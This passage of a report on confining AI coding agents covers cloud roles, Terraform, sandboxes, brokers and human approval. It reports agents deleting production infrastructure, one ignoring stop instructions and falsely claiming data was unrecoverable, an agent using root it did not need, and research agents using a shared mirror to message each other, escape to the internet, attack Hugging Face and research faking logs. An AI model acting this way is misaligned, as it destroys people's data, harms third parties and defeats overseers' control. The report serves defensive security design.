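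An organisation's service control policy is a good outer limit because somebody outside the account controls it, so even an agent that administers the whole account can't change it unless it also has authority over the organisation. Separate accounts work well with this limit. A company can keep production, development and the agent's own sandbox in different accounts and give the agent a role only in the one it manages. The company still has to check for roles that let users of one account act in another.

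In an April 2026 post on its security blog, AWS advises customers to assume that an agent can use every permission it has, whatever its task. Developers commonly let coding agents use the developers' own administrator credentials, which were safer when used by a person who could recognise a production database. AWS recommends creating narrower roles for agents. It also points out that developers must choose to use these roles, while a permissions boundary or an organisation's policy applies whether or not they cooperate.

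AWS can also mark requests that come through its managed tool servers for agents, so that a policy can, for example, let people delete something but prevent agents from doing so. The agent can't forge the mark, but it can send unmarked requests if it has a command line and can contact AWS directly with the same credential. A restriction that applies only to marked requests wouldn't block these, though limits on the credential itself would still apply.

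### Terraform's plan and apply

Terraform keeps a state file that matches the cloud resources it manages to their written description. The plan command compares the description with the state file and the actual resources, then lists the changes Terraform would make. The apply command makes those changes, and the destroy command deletes every resource recorded in the state file.

| Step | Authority it needs | What else that authority may give |
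|---|---|---|
| Read the state | Read access to the state file | Passwords and keys stored in it |
| Plan | Read access to the state and the resources | A way to run the project's code with those credentials |
| Apply or destroy | Write access to the state and the resources it changes | Power to delete anything else the credential covers |

It is sensible to restrict apply more tightly than plan, but planning also needs limits because it can run untrusted code. Terraform contacts cloud services through plugins, which are programs, and a project can also have Terraform run a program to look something up while it plans. An agent that writes or downloads a project can therefore introduce code that runs with whatever credentials Terraform has at the time. A planning agent should have read-only credentials, and its plan should run in a sandbox with limited network access.

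Read access to the state can also expose database passwords, which are often stored there in plain text. An agent that only needs to edit the description can do so without access to the state or any cloud credential. Another system can then run the plan and show the agent the result with the secrets removed.

### Three agents with production access

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes how Claude Code deleted the infrastructure of an online course platform on 26 February 2026. Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the Terraform project that already managed the platform. Claude advised keeping the two separate, but combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

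The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create it again. Grigorev stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old state file across so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude replaced the current state with the old one, then proposed using Terraform's destroy command because it would be cleaner than deleting resources one at a time. This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. The old state described the real platform, so Terraform deleted the database, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers.

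The agent's credentials allowed it to delete everything in production, including the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, with more than 1.9 million rows in one table. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) traced the incident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake caused a disaster only because the same credentials covered both the duplicates and production. A separate account for the new website, with a role that had no access to the platform, would have prevented the loss. Grigorev later considered separate accounts for development and production. He also moved the state file to shared storage, kept backups outside Terraform and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

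Another of Grigorev's measures, deletion protection, keeps AWS from deleting a database until somebody turns the protection off. It would probably have stopped this command. But he notes that another command can turn it off, so an agent whose role permits that could get around the protection.

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform, deleted a production database while SaaStr, a community for business software companies, was using it to build an application. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The incident involved no cloud administration. The agent had direct access to the database because the application used the same one for development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. SaaStr had told the agent to stop making changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but those instructions didn't change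 its permissions.

The agent also said, wrongly, that nobody could recover the data. According to Fortune (2025), SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it manually, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. Confining the agent to a separate development database would have prevented the loss.

Replit has since made that separation standard. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads from a read-only copy instead. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to production when the user publishes the application. If the agent removes a column in development, publishing can remove the live data in that column. Replit flags such changes and asks for approval first.

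The cause of the third incident is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the December interruption lasted 13 hours. The Stack repeats a senior Amazon employee's comment that the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

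Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, not AI, and that any tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and only in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did.

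The two accounts of the December event are partly compatible. An agent may have chosen a destructive action, and a misconfigured role may have allowed it. Neither account mentions lost data or lists the role's exact permissions. If the newspaper's account is right, a role that couldn't delete that environment would have prevented the interruption. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production.

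In all three cases, the agent appears to have used authority it already had. None of them is evidence that agents try to weaken their own restrictions. The Terraform case comes closest, because the agent could replace the state file, which determined what the destroy command would delete. It seems to have replaced the file by mistake.

### Authority over one's own limits

An agent can have more authority than its list of permissions shows. For example, if its credential allows it to edit one service and change its own role, it may be able to give itself permission to do almost anything. Its authority includes every action it could reach through a series of permitted changes.

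The list is reliable only if none of those changes gives the agent more authority than it started with. **An agent's authority should therefore exclude whatever defines its own limits.** María follows this rule by preventing Zhang from editing his boundary, and Podala Narasimha does so by barring agents from their own namespace.

Several things besides the permission policy define an agent's limits, including the labels and files the policy relies on, the machines and programs that enforce it, and any identity that can change these.

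| Setting | What the agent should not control | What it can still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Its own roles, its namespace's labels, admission policies, the gateway and its own node | Workloads in other namespaces, with Pod Security enforced |
| Cloud account | Its own role and boundary, the organisation's policies, its sandbox's network and any more powerful identity | Resources, and roles with boundaries, in another account |
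| Terraform | The credentials for apply, the choice of state file and the system that runs apply | The written description of the resources |

The rule also covers indirect control. If a deployment service automatically applies every change in a code repository, an agent that can edit the repository has the service's authority. The service is a confused deputy, like the Docker engine. Two agents can also easily break the rule if each manages the other's permissions. Neither can edit its own, but a malicious instruction that reaches both could lead each to remove the other's restrictions.

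The rule doesn't ensure that the limits are good. Replit's agent could have deleted SaaStr's database even if it had been unable to change any permissions. An administrator still has to decide what the agent may delete, and the rule only keeps that decision in force.

### An agent for the platform team

This rule is hard to apply to a platform team, whose job is to change roles, boundaries, networks and admission policies. An agent barred from changing anybody's limits would be of little use to the team.

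But the rule covers only the agent's own limits. In AWS's example, María sets Zhang's limits, and Zhang sets the limits of the users he creates. A platform team can put an agent in Zhang's position, with authority over application teams' roles and networks, and run the agent in an account it can't change. AWS's *Controlling Builder Team Access to Development Environments* describes a similar arrangement for human teams, who can build in their own accounts but can't change the foundation roles, the account settings or the shared network.

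This works less well for infrastructure that the agent shares with everyone else. An update to the organisation's policy may affect the agent's account along with fifty others, and a small company may run the agent in its only cluster. The team can move the agent somewhere separate, which costs money but lets the agent manage the shared parts directly. Otherwise, the agent can write the change and test it on a disposable copy, and a person can then apply it with credentials the agent doesn't have.

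A person still has to control the outermost account, because if a second agent controlled it, someone would then have to control that agent's limits. If the team has designed the levels well, the outermost settings should rarely change, so keeping them under human control need not slow down much of the agent's daily work.

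## How can an agent be given the ability without the authority?

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sets out the principle of least privilege, which they valued mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also sets out a less famous principle, least common mechanism, which is to minimise the machinery that users share, because anything shared can become a path between them.

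A technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 describes a case from its training runs that illustrates least privilege. An agent had to give a post on a test social media site a particular time, but the site had no control for setting it. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had root privileges, and used them to become root and change the time. The task did not require root, but the agent used it because it was available, and the training system rewarded the result.

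Five designs are meant to let an agent perform an operation without the wider authority that usually comes with it: a disposable machine for each task, a remote build or test service, a broker, credentials that expire quickly or stay outside the sandbox, and human approval of single actions. Most teams will need several.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to change a web service and deploy the new version to staging, a copy of the live system where a team tries changes before customers see them. The agent edits the code, tests it against a database, builds an image, publishes the image to a registry and deploys it to a Kubernetes cluster. It can edit, test and build on any machine it controls, but it needs some authority over a shared registry and cluster to publish and deploy.

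### A disposable machine for each task

The simplest design starts a new virtual machine for the task, copies the project into it and deletes the machine afterwards. The agent can be root there and run its own container engine. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source system that starts a Firecracker microVM for each job and copies in the project without its Git history or common types of credential file. Anything the agent writes outside the project folder stays in memory and disappears with the machine.

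The agent can still wreck the machine, write bad code and send the project to any server the network policy allows. Deleting the machine doesn't undo anything the agent did elsewhere.

The delay can be short. Ghosh's full set of system tests, including downloading an image and starting the microVM, took 28.5 seconds. Upkeep is a bigger burden, because somebody has to maintain the machine's kernel and base image. Each new machine also has to download its packages again unless the team provides a cache.

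If agents can write to a shared cache, what they leave there can remain after their machines are deleted. OpenAI gave each evaluation run its own container, but agents in different runs could write to the same package server. They used it to leave each other messages, tools and credentials, so later runs could build on earlier ones. A team that wants its machines to start quickly should prepare a cache that is read-only for agents.

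### A remote service for builds and tests

An agent can instead send source code to a service that builds or tests it on another machine and returns the results, so the agent's own sandbox needs no container engine. The automated jobs on GitHub and GitLab work this way. In the staging example, the service would start the database, run the tests and build the image.

Having a separate service build the agent's Dockerfile and run its tests moves the privilege to the service's machine. The agent writes both the Dockerfile and the tests, so it can run any code on that machine. The machine needs to be disposable too, and it shouldn't hold anything valuable.

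The main drawback of a remote build service is slower feedback. Every attempt involves an upload, perhaps a wait in a queue, and a build that may start without cached files. An agent fixing a difficult test failure may need dozens of attempts, so the service suits the final build better than the trial and error before it.

The design fails when a job has access to secrets and the agent can influence what the job runs. The file that defines the job is often in the same repository as the code, so an agent that can edit the code may also be able to edit the job. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents proposed a change to a private repository at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's automated service ran the agent's code, although nobody accepted the change. A team can reduce this risk by storing job definitions where the agent can't edit them and by withholding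 secrets from jobs that run unreviewed code.

### A broker with a short list of requests

A broker keeps the credentials outside the sandbox and should accept only typed requests, in which each value has a fixed form that the broker can check.

The staging example needs two kinds of request. To publish, the agent sends the broker the finished image as a file. The broker calculates the image's digest, a checksum that identifies its exact contents. It then uploads the image to one repository and returns the digest. To deploy, the agent sends only the digest. The broker confirms that it published that image, then writes its own request to the cluster, with the service's name, namespace and security settings already fixed. The agent can't ask for a privileged container because the agent's request has no field for one.

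An agent with this broker can still repeatedly deploy a faulty or malicious version of the service to staging. Limits on the size and frequency of deployments keep it from filling the registry or tying up the cluster.

Each request takes little time, but the team has to write, patch and extend the broker. If the service later needs a storage volume, somebody must add a field for it, and each new field widens the agent's authority. After enough additions, the broker may allow as much as the interface it replaced.

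The broker could also become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, because it reads untrusted files while holding credentials the agent lacks. Those credentials should cover only one repository and one service in staging, so that an agent that takes over the broker gains little. The agent must not be able to change the broker or its rules, because they define the agent's limits.

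### Credentials outside the agent's reach

When an agent has to contact a service directly, the team can issue a credential that expires within minutes, which makes a stolen copy less useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. All 14 still worked and allowed changes to the users' accounts. Credentials that lasted an hour would probably have expired long before the agents found them.

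A proxy can keep the credential out of the sandbox, as Docker Sandboxes does with the model-service password. In Tracekit Box, the agent sees a placeholder instead of the key. When a request leaves the microVM, a proxy on the host swaps in the real key, but only in one header (a labelled line at the start of a web request) and only for servers the user has linked to that key. The proxy blocks the key and the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read, and removes the key from replies. The microVM has no network card, so the agent can't bypass the proxy.

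The agent can still use a credential it never sees, so if a registry token allows its holder to delete images, the agent can delete them. Ghosh acknowledges that the system controls which servers an agent contacts but not what the agent sends them, and that an approved server that fetches things for its callers can pass data on. The proxy therefore works best with a credential that grants few permissions.

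To insert a key, the proxy has to decrypt the request, so programs inside the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs accept only their own service's certificate, so they will fail. Short-lived credentials require a service to issue them, and they may expire before a long build finishes.

Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its system checks, including checks that the key reached its intended server and was blocked when it appeared in the wrong header. Automated tests with malformed input found nine problems, which the project fixed. These results are encouraging for a first version, but they don't measure how well Tracekit Box would withstand a capable model. It also runs Firecracker without the jailer, which adds a layer of confinement around the hypervisor.

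### Human approval of single actions

An agent can be made to pause before a sensitive action until a person approves it. In the staging example, the natural time to request approval is before deployment. The request should show the code changes, the results of tests run outside the agent's machine and the image's digest. Approval should apply to the digest rather than the image's name, because the agent could otherwise replace the image after the person approved it.

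The agent can still do anything it persuades someone to approve. Claude Code's reasoning sounded logical, so Grigorev let the agent run the Terraform command that deleted the course platform.

Approval takes people's time and attention. When an agent in Tracekit Box tries to contact a server that isn't on the approved list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a decision. The system allows each microVM up to 30 new requests a minute. That limit may protect the software from overload, but nobody could properly judge a request every two seconds.

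Most of the requests behind Anthropic's 93% approval rate may have been harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Their declining attention is more worrying. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced prompts by 84% in its internal use. Neither figure measures whether people catch more of the dangerous requests when they see fewer prompts, though that is reasonable to expect.

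A sandbox and human approval therefore work well together. An agent in a private microVM can install packages, start databases and rebuild the image without asking, so the developer can concentrate on whether to approve the deployment.

A second model can also screen requests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records of the July incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. OpenAI chose those runs knowing they had gone wrong, so the result gives little indication of how often the reviewer would interrupt ordinary work. An automatic reviewer can reduce the number of approval prompts, but Anthropic's classifier missed some overeager behaviour, so a person should still approve the few actions that would be hard to reverse.

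### The staging change under three arrangements

This table lists the authority the agent gains at each step, assuming the shared Docker engine runs as root on an ordinary Linux host.

| Step | Shared Docker socket | Private microVM | MicroVM with a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the service | The project, and root on the host through the engine | A copy of the project | A copy of the project |
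| Test against a database | Every container on the host | Containers in the microVM | Containers in the microVM |
| Build the image | The host's engine | The microVM's engine | The microVM's engine |
| Publish the image | The developer's saved registry login | A registry credential in the microVM | Permission to submit images for one repository |
| Deploy to staging | The developer's cluster login | A cluster credential in the microVM | Permission to run a published image as one service |

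With the shared socket, the agent can take over the host while it is still editing code, which requires no privilege at all.

The private microVM solves this problem for editing, testing and building, but the developer still has to decide when to supply the credentials. If the developer supplies them at the start, the agent has them while it installs packages and reads unfamiliar documentation, which is when prompt injection is most likely. Waiting until the tests pass helps less than it seems to, because malicious code may already be running in the microVM and could use the credentials once they are supplied.

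The broker keeps the registry and cluster credentials out of the microVM. A developer who deploys once a week may not need to build a broker. The agent can stop once it has built the image, and the developer can publish and deploy it by hand.

### How a package mirror became a way out

The strongest evidence against trusting a broker comes from OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI used the commercial product Artifactory to run a package mirror, a server that downloads software packages and hands out copies, so that agents could install software without open internet access. The mirror was in effect a broker, because it sat outside the sandboxes and fetched packages that the agents couldn't fetch themselves.

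The trouble began on 8 May 2026, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't download. It tried to reach them through the mirror and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the mirror asking others to upload a file it was missing. Many agents shared a credential that let them write files to the mirror, so they could use the mirror as a message board without exploiting any flaw. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them use the mirror to contact outside servers.

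OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date | What staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and some agents had reached the internet | The leaders who later handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network and using the mirror to communicate | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
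| 5 July | The mirror had crashed, and somebody had gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new work and resumed evaluations on 7 July |

By 8 July, agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt mirror and had a new message board. They were working on the ExploitGym hacking test with some of their usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

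Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems, and took credentials, private code and a limited amount of other private data. By 19 July, agents also controlled one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI, on 20 July, to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, and says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

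In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's shorter account supports METR's conclusion. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

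The agents worked under unusual conditions, with a hacking assignment, reduced safeguards, some apparently impossible tasks and a lot of time. But the agent given the spreadsheet task, which was much closer to everyday work, also tried to get around the network block.

The mirror was also a poor example of a narrow broker. It accepted files as well as supplying them, had administrator accounts, could run added programs and had its own internet connection. A mirror that only supplied a fixed set of packages and had no internet connection would have given the agents much less to exploit. Giving each run its own mirror, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, would have prevented the agents from using it as a message board. The incident is strong evidence against sharing a large general-purpose server among agents as if it were a narrow broker. It is weaker evidence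 against a small program that accepts two kinds of request, though such a program can also have flaws.

### Rebuilding the boundary

After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment and required its research workloads to run in microVMs. OpenAI's August plan added two independent layers of network control and measures to stop agents or compromised services from changing their own network limits.

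The early changes did not stop a research model from reaching an outside chatbot on 20 September through a misconfigured name-lookup server. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that monitoring detected this in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, its second pause after a containment failure. OpenAI resumed on 1 October.

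OpenAI described its new approach on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its frontier models now do all their reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards for completing tasks, with an offline copy of web content, so they can practise searching and browsing without contacting live sites. The data centres keep some outside connections for running and monitoring experiments, so the models' isolation still depends on internal controls. According to a statement quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

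During the pause, OpenAI had its own models attack the new defences. It told them to escape from isolated environments, reach forbidden services and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The models found previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes, including ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI says it fixed what they found. According to Radar Digital, the tests found no simple route to the internet that monitoring would have missed.

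On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers its models from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. This addresses the long delay in September, but the 35 seconds are counted from the order, so a breach that nobody notices can last much longer.

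Developers can copy part of this approach by putting approved packages and base images in a read-only store, so the agent can edit, test and build without the internet. Publishing and deploying still involve live systems, so those requests have to go through a broker or a person.

### Checking what leaves the sandbox

A sandbox protects the machine where the agent builds an image, but it doesn't make the image safe. A Dockerfile can install a malicious package that does no harm in an empty microVM. When the cluster runs the image in staging, the same package may have access to database passwords, internal services and a kernel shared with other containers.

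The team first has to make sure staging runs the image it checked. During the July incident, a flaw in the mirror, CVE-2026-66384, let an agent store its own image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute. Requesting images by digest prevents such substitutions, because an image with different contents has a different digest.

A digest identifies an image but doesn't show that its contents are safe. A stricter approach is to ignore the agent's finished image and have a separate service rebuild it from reviewed source code. This requires a second build, but source code is easier to review than a packaged file system. A scanner can then check for packages with known flaws, though it will usually miss a malicious line in the application's own code. Rebuilding also doesn't help if the source depends on a malicious package.

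The tests also need to run again outside the agent's machine, because a message from the agent that all tests passed is not enough to justify a deployment. METR found that agents in the July incident extensively researched ways to fake, edit or delete records of their own work. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that reached its graders and monitors. A system that relied on records kept in the sandbox would have had less protection.

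The broker should set the configuration the image runs with. It can deny root and extra Linux capabilities, give the service a database account that works only in staging, and limit the service's outgoing connections. A malicious image could still damage staging data, so staging shouldn't contain copies of customers' records.

Source code needs similar care when it returns to the developer's computer. Tracekit Box returns the agent's changes as a list of edits, decides on every file before writing any, and requires explicit consent for sensitive files. It also keeps a signed record of these decisions. As Ghosh notes, a valid record doesn't prove that the work was correct or harmless, so somebody still has to read the changes.

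### Can isolation keep pace with the agents?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discusses this dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), mostly by weighing other people's arguments. In his account, the July incident provides evidence for both sides. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the mirror that OpenAI could not have patched in advance. But OpenAI also rebuilt the mirror without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

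Some people doubt that isolation can keep up with improving models, because the defender has to close every route while an agent needs only one. As models improve, they find routes that people have missed. In Dinaburg's test, a model escaped from a virtual machine three times, and OpenAI's models later escaped from machines that the company had hardened. Green adds that Anthropic has found similar incidents in its own evaluations, so the problem isn't confined to one company's mistakes.

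One argument for isolation is that many of the failures were ordinary. OpenAI's agents benefited from a shared credential, an unpatched kernel, a misconfigured server and warnings that staff didn't act on, all of which better maintenance would have removed. Defenders can also use capable models to search their own systems for flaws first, as OpenAI now does. Some measures don't depend on finding flaws. For example, an agent inside a microVM with no network card can't exploit a misconfigured one.

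iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* takes a position between these two. It knows of no single solution and recommends familiar measures applied more thoroughly: narrow credentials, limits on how far damage can spread, quick fixes, close monitoring and separate kernels for untrusted work. It also warns that limited network access quickly becomes full internet access.

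Much of the disagreement depends on whether defenders can test a boundary with a model at least as capable as the one it will confine. A sandbox that withstands today's best model may fail against its successor, and nobody can test with the successor until it exists. OpenAI has responded by making continuous security testing a condition for new training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes eventually turning these documents into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

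Isolation also doesn't have to be the only safeguard. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and tools from its Codex product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. Both results come from OpenAI's own analysis after the event, when it knew what to look for, but they still suggest that a team should combine strong isolation with monitoring and better-behaved models.

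The doubters are probably right that an unchanged boundary won't hold indefinitely against improving models. The number of routes through it therefore matters. Each time a team adopts a stronger model, it can thoroughly retest a broker that accepts two kinds of request, but it can't realistically retest everything a Docker engine or a commercial package server can do.
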